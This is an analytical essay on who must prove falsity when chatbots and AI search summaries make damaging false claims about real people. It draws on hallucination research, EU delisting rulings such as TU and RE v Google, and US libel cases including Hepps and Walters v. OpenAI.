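# Who must prove falsity when language models generate damaging claims about real people

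## How models make false claims about people, and what a burden of proof decides

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting text, piece by piece, from patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing. These models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and produce the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. People use both to find out about other people, and some of the answers falsely state as fact that a named person committed a crime or other misconduct. If the person objects and the company does not take their word for it, the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence does not settle whether the claim is true. Legal systems disagree about who should bear that burden.

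Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public then told him that ChatGPT had named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal of the early 2000s, which involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that the output said he had pleaded guilty, been convicted of bribing foreign officials and been sentenced to prison. Hood was the whistleblower who helped expose the bribery. He took the first steps towards suing OpenAI but decided not to go ahead, so no court had to decide who should prove what. Wilding (2024) reports that he expected a fight with a US company to be difficult, and that he would have struggled to prove that anyone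 beyond the first user had seen the false answer. By the time he made that decision, ChatGPT 4.0 no longer produced it.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the other case. In 2025 a graphic designer illustrated a *Sydney Morning Herald* story about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in 1970. The story reported that her alleged murderer had been named under parliamentary privilege. The newspaper credited the illustrator as usual, but Google's AI summary linked the credited name to the child's and presented the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected the error.

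### Why thin data leads to invention

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives high probability to text that people wrote. Nothing in this process looks a person up or checks a sentence against a record. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) explains that training produces statistical associations between tokens rather than a store of documents, and that these associations often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits how well a model can reconstruct their individual details. This is probably what happened in Hood's case. His name appeared near words about bribes and guilt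 in the training text, and a sentence about a man in a bribery scandal most often continues with his conviction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain why a model with no information about someone would produce a falsehood instead of "I don't know". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

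Their argument runs as follows. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only have picked it up from text that mentions it. Some birthdays (Einstein's) turn up many times in the training text, some turn up once, perhaps in an obituary, and some never do. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much probability lies on things the sample has missed altogether. So if many birthdays appear only once, many more never appeared. But the training text mostly gives a date where a date belongs, so a model that matches the statistics of that text will give one too, and for each person 364 of the possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

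error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies. With a lot of text and ordinary training, the terms after s become small. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

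The analogy with accusations is imperfect. Most people have not committed fraud, and a model that had learned this pattern should usually answer "no" when asked, without further context, whether a stranger has. The risk is greater when the question already links the person to a scandal ("what was Hood's role in the affair?"), because the typical continuation is then damaging and the model has little information about the individual to counter it.

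The bound also applies only to a model that has completed just the first stage of training. Companies then train it further, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They also point out that a model that answered a fixed list of questions and declined all others would make no such errors. Fabrication therefore results from how companies build and grade models, and some of it is avoidable.

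Language models have little data on a typical person. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 people and things. They explicitly invited the models to reply "unknown" and counted only answers that contained a specific, true fact that nobody could guess. Answers about working researchers met this standard in 40% of attempts. For gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad the figure was 12%, and most people have left less of a written trace than those medallists. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 303 ordinary EU residents. It reached 60% accuracy on only 11 of 50 personal attributes. These included gender, hair colour and languages, and a stranger might guess several of the 11 from the name.

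### What looking things up changes

Many products now use retrieval, in which the system searches for documents when the user asks a question and gives the model passages from them to base its answer on. The model still writes token by token, but having the relevant text helps a lot. OpenAI tested seven of its models, from the GPT-5 generation and earlier, on FActScore, a benchmark of generated biographies. Without web access, their average error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. OpenAI retested five of them with browsing on, and the rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%.

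It changes the errors but does not end them. The clearest recent measurement is of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries involved in the illustrator's case. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the start-up Oumi tested them for the *New York Times*. The team typed questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, into Google Search and saved each overview with the passages it linked to. GPT-5 judged whether the answer was right, and Oumi's own checking model judged whether the linked passages supported each claim. People verified a small sample of these judgments. Of the 1,609 overviews in the final analysis, all generated with Google's Gemini 3, 9% gave a wrong answer, 39% were right and fully supported, and 52% gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the linked passages did not support.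 On the 158 questions where Oumi could compare Gemini 3 with its predecessor, wrong answers had fallen from 11% to 6%, while right answers with an unsupported claim had risen from 37% to 56%.

According to The Decoder, Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". It mainly objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own cleaned-up version are within about 3% of each other, which answers the objection about mistakes better than the one about searches. Webb also concedes that an overview may draw on text Google does not disclose, so some "unsupported" claims may have had support. The study used quiz questions, so the 9% is not a rate of false accusations, and the rate for questions about somebody's conduct could be higher or lower.

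### Kinds of output

Four kinds of output about people behave very differently once somebody objects to them.

A fabricated claim is a generated statement about a person that no source contains. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, mention Walters, a Georgia radio host. When a journalist asked ChatGPT a question, it made up an embezzlement and attributed it to Walters. Binns also found a quotation under his name on a clickbait site he had never spoken to, and suspects that a language model generated it.

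A conflated claim attributes facts about one person to another. The illustrator's case is an example. So, at its core, is Hood's, since the bribery was real but the people he had reported were the guilty ones. Binns and Edwards cite Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert whom ChatGPT merged with a convicted terrorist of the same name. Conflation can also happen without a shared name. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) describes how Microsoft's Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as the culprit in crimes whose trials he had covered. The AI Incident Database lists a Google summary that wrongly attributed a conviction for sexual offences to the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac, apparently through mistaken identity, after which a venue reportedly cancelled his concert.

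A repeated claim is one that a model takes from a source, whether the source is right or wrong. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026) describes a case in which somebody vandalised Sam Altman's Wikipedia page, and Google's search displayed the false news of his death until Google and Wikipedia intervened. Here the model may have repeated its source accurately, and the fault lies in the source.

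The last kind is accurate but unwelcome information, such as an old fraud conviction that the person would rather nobody found. I include it because some people will call it false. All four kinds can be written in the same fluent prose, and a company that receives a complaint often cannot tell from the output alone which kind it is.

### Who loses when the evidence settles nothing

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle whether a claim is true. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. "More likely than not" is a common standard, while "manifest", meaning obvious from the evidence, is far more demanding. The evidential burden is a smaller duty to put forward enough evidence for a point to be considered, and it can shift between the sides during a dispute.

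Tomas Verrill, an invented person, kept the accounts of a rowing club until the summer of 2019. A chatbot answers a question about him by stating that he defrauded the club of £14,000. Verrill objects, and an adjudicator investigates. The club did lose about that much money, but a flood destroyed its ledgers. One former committee member says Verrill left for a better job, and another says he left under suspicion. There is no police report or newspaper story. The adjudicator finds both witnesses honest and cannot determine whether the fraud happened.

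The witnesses and the missing ledgers are the same whoever bears the burden of proof, and neither Verrill nor the provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public) meets it. The claim therefore stays if Verrill must prove it false and is removed if the provider must prove it true.

| What the evidence shows | Verrill must prove it false, more likely than not | Verrill must prove it manifestly false | Provider must prove it true, more likely than not |
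|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards fraud | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Settles nothing | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Leans towards innocence | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Obvious mix-up with another person | Goes | Goes | Goes |

With the standard at "more likely than not", moving the burden from Verrill to the provider changes the result in only one row. Perfectly balanced evidence must be rare, but that row also covers disputes with almost no evidence on either side, and fabricated claims about private conduct will often fall there. Conflated claims more often leave evidence, because there is a real culprit, so the burden matters less for them and the standard hardly matters. Putting the burden on people in Verrill's position leaves false accusations attached to some innocent people's names, while putting it on the provider removes some true accusations.

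The evidential burden can shift to the provider even when the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Suppose Verrill bears the burden of proof and produces a letter from the new employer, dated before anyone noticed the missing money. The letter is weak evidence of innocence, but the provider now has to answer it, perhaps with the article or court file that its system drew on. If the provider offers nothing, Verrill's burden becomes much easier to meet, and the adjudicator may well accept Verrill's account on the strength of the letter alone.

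### Proving that something never happened

Verrill would struggle to prove the claim false even without the flood, because no single document could show that he never stole from the club, though one could show that he did. Proving a general negative, such as "Verrill has never defrauded anyone", would require checking every occasion on which he might have done so. This gets harder with time, because people keep records of what happened and seldom of what did not.

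Proving falsity is easy when the claim is specific enough for a record to contradict it. A clean criminal record refutes a claim of a conviction if it covers the country in question, but it cannot refute a claim that someone committed a crime and was never prosecuted. An alibi can refute a claim that gives a date and a place. In a case of wrong identity, the person can point to the right one, or at least to the document that caused the confusion, as the illustrator could with a newspaper credit. Hood's case was easier still, because the Victorian Supreme Court had publicly commended his courage as a whistleblower, and official records could contradict the prison term ChatGPT attributed to him.

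The details a model adds to make a story fluent are often the ones that show it is false, so a vague insinuation is harder to disprove. Bernklau faced both kinds of claim in one answer from Copilot. The answer included a conviction for child abuse, which a certificate from the authorities could disprove, and a career as a conman preying on widowers, with no trial or date to check. Against the second claim, he could offer only the improbability of the story and his own court reports, which explain where it came from.

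## Delisting law asks the complainant for evidence of manifest falsehood

Before chatbots existed, people were already complaining that searches on their names led to pages with false information, and European courts have worked out who must prove what in those cases. The remedy is delisting, in which the search engine removes a link from the results for a person's name while the linked page stays online.

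### Why a search engine answers for its results

Delisting law starts from Google Spain (case C-131/12), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 13 May 2014. Mario Costeja González had complained that a search on his name led to old newspaper notices about a forced sale of his property to recover debts. EU data protection law places its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Google denied being a controller. According to lecture notes from Universität Greifswald, it argued that it neither knew about the personal data nor controlled them. The Court held that a search engine operator is a controller because it decides the purposes and means of its own activity, which is to find pages, index them, store them temporarily and present them in a chosen order. It read the word "controller" broadly to give people effective protection.

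The Court treated the harm from a search engine as separate from the harm done by the publisher. A search engine brings a newspaper's page to people who would never have found it and lists it with whatever else is online about the same person, so anyone who types the name can build up a fairly detailed profile. The operator is responsible for displaying these links, not for the page itself. The person's rights to privacy and data protection generally outweigh the public's interest in finding the page by name, but the balance can tip the other way, for instance when the person plays a role in public life.

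The Court also limited a search engine operator's duty to what falls within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In GC and Others (2019), the Court took this to mean that an operator checks a link when somebody asks it to and need not vet its whole index in advance.

Costeja González complained that the notices were old, so Google Spain did not settle how to handle a complaint that a page is false. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law since May 2018, covers erasure and makes an exception in Article 17(3)(a) where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A search engine relies on this exception to keep a link, and whether it applies can depend on whether the page is true.

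### Two managers, three articles and a refusal

TU and RE v Google (C-460/20) settled the point. Ulgen (2023), in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, reprints the judgment with a commentary. The Court identifies the complainants only by initials. TU sat on the board of an investment company, owned all of its shares and had stakes in several related firms. RE, TU's partner, had authority to act for one of those firms until May 2015. In April and June 2015 a New York company, G-LLC, published three articles on its website criticising the group's investment model. One included photographs of TU in a luxury car, in a helicopter and in front of an aeroplane, and of RE in a convertible.

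G-LLC said its purpose was to prevent fraud through investigation and transparency. Other publications accused it of something close to blackmail, saying it published damaging reports about companies and then offered to delete them for money. TU and RE said that G-LLC had done this to them. They asked Google to remove links to the articles and the photo thumbnails from searches for their names. Google refused, citing the articles' professional context and saying it was unaware of any inaccuracy in them. DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2023), a legal newsletter for German universities, reports that Google told the pair it could not judge whether the articles were correct.

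Two courts in Cologne sided with Google in 2017 and 2018. The appeal court reasoned that a search engine usually has no legal relationship with the people who write the pages it lists, and cannot investigate their facts or hear their side. The search engine therefore has to act only when a complaint reveals a flagrant and clearly discernible breach of the law, and the complainant must prove falsity.

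Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less comfortable with this. In July 2020 it observed that putting the whole burden on either party would not strike a fair balance between their rights. It suggested that because TU and RE at least knew whether the articles were true, they should first sue the publisher wherever they reasonably could, if only for a provisional order. It would have excused people when the publisher was anonymous or could not be served with papers. The German judges asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this approach. They also asked whether the article a preview image came from should count in justifying the image, even though the search results do not show that article.

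Before the Court ruled, its Advocate General, Giovanni Pitruzzella, gave an independent opinion. Erdos (2023) reports in *An Accurate Thumbnail of European Data Protection and Search Engine Indexing* that Pitruzzella rejected TU and RE's proposal that Google should presume a page false because the person concerned says so. He also rejected Google's position that publishers alone should settle disputes about accuracy. He wanted the complainant to bring prima facie evidence, enough to make the claim credible at first sight, unless that was manifestly impossible or excessively difficult. The search engine would then have to make checks and, where possible, quickly put the complaint to the publisher. In the meantime, it might have to suspend the link or mark it as contested to avoid irreparable harm.

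### What the Court decided

In its judgment of 8 December 2022, the Court began with a principle that favours the complainant. It held in paragraph 65 that freedom of information no longer counts in the balance once a part of the information that is not minor in relation to the whole "proves to be inaccurate". The rights to inform and to be informed "cannot include the right to disseminate and have access to such information". Freedom of information therefore cannot justify keeping a false page in the search results, even if the page concerns a politician. The principle covers only statements of fact, because nobody can prove or disprove a value judgment. It could apply to the claim that managers took deposits without a licence, but mostly not to the claim that their investment model is reckless.

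Under paragraph 68, the person making the request must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate. But they need to supply only the evidence they can reasonably be required to look for in the circumstances. The Court also rejected the Federal Court's suggestion. In principle, the person does not need to have a court decision against the publisher when they make the request, not even a provisional one, because that would be an unreasonable burden.

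The operator has to weigh what it receives, but it does not have to investigate the facts or arrange a debate with the publisher. The Court declined to follow Pitruzzella on this point.

Under paragraph 72, the operator must delist if the person submits relevant and sufficient evidence establishing that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. It must also delist if the person produces a court decision against the publisher that finds the information "at least prima facie, inaccurate". Under paragraph 73, the operator may keep the link if there is no such decision and the inaccuracy "is not obvious" from the evidence supplied. If the page is likely to contribute to a debate of public interest, the Court wants particular weight given to freedom of expression.

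If the operator refuses a request, the person who made it can go to a data protection regulator or a court, which makes the necessary checks and can order the operator to act. If the operator knows of ongoing court or administrative proceedings about the page's accuracy, it must add a warning to the search results, regardless of who is likely to win.

The word "reasonably" in paragraph 68 limits how hard a person must search for evidence, but it does not lower the standard that the evidence must reach. A complainant who has collected everything that could be expected still loses under paragraph 73 if the evidence leaves the matter arguable. A judge's provisional finding that the page looks false at first sight is enough, but documents the complainant sends directly to Google must make the falsity obvious.

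The parties and judges had between them proposed five different answers.

| Proposal | What the complainant must bring | What the search engine must do | If the truth stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU and RE | A statement that the page is false | Delist | Link goes |
| Google | A complaint to the publisher instead | Nothing | Link stays |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2020 | At least a provisional court ruling, where suing the publisher is reasonable | Follow the ruling | Link stays if the complainant could have sued and did not |
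| Advocate General | Prima facie evidence, with an exception for impossible cases | Make checks, ask the publisher where possible, suspend or mark the link if necessary | Link stays if substantial doubts about falsity remain |
| Court of Justice | Evidence that makes the falsity obvious | Assess that evidence and warn of proceedings it knows of | Link stays |

Only TU and RE's own proposal would have removed a link while the truth of its content was still in doubt. Pitruzzella and the Court agreed that the complainant should lose if the truth cannot be resolved, but they disagreed about how much work Google must do first. Pitruzzella would have let a credible complaint shift the evidential burden to the search engine, whereas the Court's rule leaves that burden with the complainant until the evidence is overwhelming.

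### How the German courts applied it

The Federal Court of Justice decided the case on 23 May 2023, about eight years after TU and RE first sued. They lost on the articles. According to the law firm HÄRTING, one article did not refer to the claimant closely enough. This was presumably the April 2015 article, which Google had shown only for searches on company names. For the other two, TU and RE had not given Google the necessary proof that the contents were obviously incorrect. Meyer and Rempe (2024), in *Aktuelle Rechtsentwicklungen bei Suchmaschinen im Jahre 2023*, explain that a judgment against the website would have counted as proof, and other good evidence could have too. TU and RE had never sued G-LLC, and the court relied on the Cologne appeal court's findings that they had supplied neither kind of proof.

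The complainants won on the photographs. Google had taken pictures out of an article and shown them with no explanation, and the judges found that a picture of a stranger in a convertible gives the public no information it needs. Etteldorf (2023), in *Federal Court of Justice rules on de-referencing of search listings and thumbnails*, describes the ruling as treating the preview image as a separate publication by the search engine, which has to be lawful in its own right. Google could not rely on the article's justification. Pitruzzella had gone further and written that with such images the operator "appears to act not only as an intermediary but rather as a content creator". The complainants did not have to prove anything false to win this part of the case, which will matter when we ask whether a generated sentence is more like a link or a thumbnail.

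Lower courts had already begun to apply the test. In *Voraussetzungen eines Auslistungsanspruchs gegen Suchmaschinenbetreiber*, decided by Munich's regional court (LG München I) in March 2023, the claimant had run a German company's truck and bus business in China. News organisations reported that in November 2016 he started a quarrel over a parking space in Beijing, insulted the Chinese people, used pepper spray on a bystander and was dismissed over the insults. He sued over some thirty links, including reports by the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters. He said a dealer had staged the incident in revenge for the termination of his contract. In November 2020 the claimant's lawyer wrote to Google that his client could prove the reports wrong.

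He told the court that two later employers had dropped him because of the articles, one on his first day and the other less than a week before he was due to start. Google replied that he had asserted falsity without proving it, and that he could not make up for this by producing evidence for the first time in court. He submitted a video, but Google disputed that it showed the incident and said that its content did not support his story anyway. The court dismissed the claim because his bare assertion was not enough and he had not provided sufficient evidence that the reports were obviously incorrect. The rule did not require the court to decide whether he was telling the truth.

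Meyer and Rempe mention a regional court in Heidelberg that also demanded concrete proof. They also describe a Cologne decision of October 2023 that applies similar reasoning to questions of law. An intermediary for investments in cannabis plantations wanted Google to remove a critical page from its index, and the case depended on whether the page's links and quotations were lawful under copyright. The court called this a highly complex legal question, so any breach was not obvious and Google did not have to do anything more.

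### The case for the rule

Search engines argue that they have little means of knowing whether a page is accurate. Google did not write the articles about TU and RE, had no contact with their sources and had no files of its own to check. There are billions of pages like these, and the person named on a page usually knows far more about the events than the operator does. A search engine can still compare a complaint with the documents attached to it, which is roughly what the Court asks. Hopkins, in Panopticon's *Erasure requests*, reads the judgment as an attempt to burden neither side unreasonably.

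The Court's main reason was to protect the public's access to information. If an operator had to investigate every disputed page, it could avoid the work by delisting pages almost automatically. An investigation costs money, and a single link to an article about an obscure investment firm earns Google next to nothing. Accurate reporting would then become hard to find even though no judge had reviewed it. The Court gave no figures on how often this would happen, but the pressure toward delisting is hard to dispute.

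A press-freedom advocate would add that the request goes from the person to the search engine, and the journalist has no right under this rule to be heard before the link disappears. The people with the strongest motive to call a report false include those whom it accurately exposes. Articles warning investors about a risky scheme are an example, and Pitruzzella stressed how much such information matters in a high-risk sector. In the Munich case, a rule of the kind TU and RE proposed would have removed some thirty news reports on one man's word.

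The fear of automatic delisting is a reason not to make Google investigate, but it is a weaker reason to require that falsity be "manifest". Google could refrain from investigating and still ask whether the complainant's documents make falsity more likely than not. The better defence of "manifest" is that the operator sees only the complainant's evidence, which will usually look persuasive on its own. A company that has not heard the publisher should therefore delist only when no reply could plausibly change the answer. This defence would lose most of its force if the operator had to hear the publisher, as Pitruzzella proposed.

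The rule also helps complainants, because under the Federal Court's suggestion many of them would have had to sue before Google would look at their request. Meyer and Rempe report that German commentators mostly approved of the outcome. Mörsdorf welcomed the clarity that no prior judgment is necessary but called the result a thorny path for both sides, because the operator alone now has to decide what is true and faces considerable liability if it gets this wrong.

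### People with good but contestable evidence

The main objection is that the rule fails people who are probably right but cannot make it obvious. Suppose a local website, not a chatbot, had accused Tomas Verrill, the accountant of the flooded rowing club, of taking the £14,000. He sends Google the letter from his new employer and a statement from the committee member who remembers him leaving for a better job. An adjudicator might well find it more likely than not that he is innocent. But Google can answer that another member remembers it differently and that the file doesn't make his innocence obvious, and paragraph 73 allows it to keep the link. The accusation then stays in the results even if it is false and, under paragraph 65, nobody has a right to find it.

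Ulgen also criticises the Court for setting a high burden without explaining how an individual could meet it, and for leaving its interpretation to companies that need not establish the facts. It is unclear what evidence would be enough in practice. DataGuidance reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, asked in effect what sufficient evidence looks like, gave the example of a court decision against the website operator, although the Court said complainants do not need one. DFN likewise leaves open how a court should judge what effort is reasonable in an individual case.

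Erdos argues that the Court misread the GDPR and built a special regime for search engines, citing the exception for freedom of expression while passing over provisions that support the opposite conclusion. Article 16, the right to have inaccurate data corrected, is not subject to that exception. Article 18(1)(a) lets a person have processing restricted whenever they contest the accuracy of data, for as long as the controller needs to verify it. Read literally, this would give Verrill a temporary suspension while Google checked. Erdos also doubts that a company with Google's resources would find investigation an excessive burden. The Court's ruling is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, since a controller that need not investigate has nothing to do while the restriction lasts. The text supports Erdos, but applied literally to search, Article 18 would also let anyone temporarily suspend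 a true report by disputing it, so the Court's worry about accurate information applies to his solution as much as to Pitruzzella's.

On the day in 2020 when Germany's Federal Court referred TU and RE's case, it ruled in another case that search engines must weigh all the rights involved in a request. Under its earlier case law, they had been required to act only on obvious violations. The law firm Noerr welcomed the change in *News on the 'right to be forgotten'* because otherwise the right "would too often be an empty promise". Two years later, the judgment in TU and RE's case brought back the "obvious" standard for disputes about truth. Erdos points out that the judgment covers only requests that rest on inaccuracy alone. People whose requests also involve sensitive data, private life or events long past can still ask for a fuller examination.

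Defenders reply that Google's refusal is not final. Paragraph 75 requires that the person can go to a regulator or a court, and the Court considered judges best placed to carry out a complex balancing exercise. On this view, the manifest standard lets a private company decide clear cases quickly and leaves arguable ones to a body that can hear both sides. A complaint to the regulator is free, so this route is open to people who could never afford to sue.

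That reply is fair if the regulator or judge then decides the question afresh on an ordinary standard of proof, but the German decisions suggest that judges may not. The Federal Court asked whether TU and RE had given Google proof that the articles about them were obviously inaccurate, rather than whether the articles were probably false. This is the same test the operator applies, and the Munich court used it too. Erdos reads paragraph 75 as leaving room for a court or regulator to reach a different result from the operator. The wording supports him, but it did not help the claimants in these two cases.

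Going to court is also slow and expensive. The Munich manager waited 28 months between his request and the judgment, and then had to pay the costs of a case that the court valued at €615,106, including the damages claims. Starting proceedings does bring an immediate warning in the search results, and the person doesn't have to prove anything about the page to get it. Erdos asks why a warning should depend on a pending case, when the accuracy of a page can be reasonably in dispute without one. Verrill, who had a letter, a friendly witness and no lawyer, could get his warning by complaining to the regulator, provided the regulator opened proceedings and Google learned of them.

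## United States libel law makes the claimant prove falsity and fault

In Europe, someone who wants a search result removed as false has to provide evidence that it is false. In the United States, someone who sues for libel usually has to prove falsity, and must also prove that the publisher was at fault. Fault depends on what people at the publisher knew or how carefully they worked, which is hard to apply to a chatbot because no person chose the words. Three lawsuits over generated accusations have produced rulings, in Georgia, Delaware and Illinois. The companies have mostly contested fault and whether any reader took the output seriously, rather than whether the accusations were true.

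### How the burden moved to the claimant

The American states inherited the English common law of libel, under which courts presumed that a damaging statement was false, so the claimant did not have to prove it. The publisher could avoid liability by proving the statement true, but an honest mistake was no defence. Tomas Verrill would win under this rule because no evidence can settle whether he stole from the rowing club.

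The Supreme Court began to change libel law in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). In March 1960 the *Times* had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. The advertisement wrongly said that police had ringed a college campus and had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. Under Alabama law the newspaper could defend itself only by proving the advertisement true in every detail.

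The Court threw out the award. Justice Brennan wrote that mistakes are inevitable in free debate, which needs "breathing space" to survive. He explained that a defence of truth was not enough because some publishers would hold back true criticism if they had to prove it, either doubting that they could do so in court or fearing the expense. The Court therefore required public officials to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not mean spite, and the Court later explained recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures.

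The Court's treatment of the newspaper's files in *Sullivan* matters for companies that run models. The *Times* had articles on file that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The Court held that this did not prove the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because the claimant had to show that the people responsible for publishing it had the required state of mind.

Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) dealt with private people. A magazine had falsely described Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, as a communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that states may let such claimants win without proving actual malice, because private people have not sought attention and have fewer ways to answer a falsehood in public. States must still require some fault, and most chose negligence. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury,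 but must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

*Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) moved the burden of proving falsity onto private claimants. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had reported that Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of stores, had links to organised crime and used them to influence state government. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove this true, but the Supreme Court struck down that requirement by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor placed the burden on the claimant, knowing that some false statements would escape liability, because making publishers prove truth would deter true statements. Justice Stevens, dissenting, called this "a pernicious result". He wrote that an honourable person may be unable to disprove gossip because records are lost or there were no eyewitnesses. Verrill's flooded ledgers are an example of such lost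 records.

### What Hepps left open

The holding applies "at least where a newspaper publishes speech of public concern". In a footnote, O'Connor left open what rule applies when the defendant is not part of the media, how strong a private claimant's proof of falsity must be, and whether a state could offer a claimant a court declaration that a statement is false, without damages. She added that the Constitution does not necessarily displace the common law when a private person sues over speech of purely private concern.

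| Claimant and subject | Who bears the burden on truth | Fault the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, matter of public concern | Claimant | Actual malice, by clear and convincing evidence |
| Private person, matter of public concern, media defendant | Claimant | At least negligence; actual malice for presumed or punitive damages |
| Private person, matter of public concern, other defendant | Open after Hepps | At least negligence, as most courts read Gertz |
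| Private person, purely private matter | State law decides, and may choose the defendant | State law decides, within limits the Supreme Court has not settled |

Whether an AI company counts as a media defendant is unsettled, but American judges have become reluctant to distinguish the press from other speakers. Justice Brennan objected to the distinction in Hepps. In Citizens United (2010) the Supreme Court denied that the institutional press has greater constitutional privileges than other speakers, and in 2014 a federal appeal court gave a blogger the protection of Gertz. A company that answers millions of questions a day about public affairs has at least as good a claim to that protection as a blogger. However, those decisions all protect people who meant to communicate something, and in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to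 hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts settled on the view that it is not speech, the constitutional reason for making claimants prove falsity would disappear, and states could make AI companies prove truth. Courts seem more likely to treat providers as publishers, since the public's interest in accurate answers is much the same whoever compiles them.

The exception for private matters looks more useful to someone like Verrill. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court treated the report as a private matter and let the contractor recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice. A chatbot's answer to one user about a rowing club's former bookkeeper resembles that credit report, but the answer is also an accusation of crime, which judges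 often regard as a public concern. Whether Verrill had to prove falsity could depend on which state he sued in and whether the judge considered the rowing club's finances a public concern.

### Why Section 230 probably does not help

Most American websites never have to argue about falsity or fault when users post lies, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a user lies about Verrill on Facebook, Verrill can sue the user but not Facebook.

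Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents an embezzlement, the user has typed a question and the company's own system has composed the accusation, so no one else provided the content. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) therefore conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect generated content. Their reasoning is strongest for fabricated claims, but it also applies to conflated claims, because the system creates the false connection between two people even when every fact came from a website. A company could plausibly claim immunity, however, for a summary that copies a sentence word for word from someone else's page.

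### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT accused of embezzlement, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. The journalist Frederick Riehl had received the accusation after asking ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first responded that it could not open the link he gave it, and produced the false information only after further questions. According to Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), ChatGPT's output described Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's founder, as suing Walters for embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found out within about 90 minutes that the story was untrue and never published it.

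The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, and the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. The case then went through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence and answer the other's questions. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason gave summary judgment for OpenAI, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that she ruled on three independent grounds.

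Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers about mistakes, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". According to AEI, ChatGPT's responses to him had also included a statement that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed.

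This is persuasive about Riehl, but few readers are in his position. The people who told Brian Hood what ChatGPT had written about him did not sit on the board of the institution involved. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that no one could ever win a case of this kind if a general disclaimer were enough. Eugene Volokh had argued against that outcome in "Large Libel Models?" (2023), an early and influential article. Someone who passes on a rumour and adds that it may be wrong is still liable for the rumour. Cason did not have to protect every company with a disclaimer, because the warnings Riehl saw were so specific.

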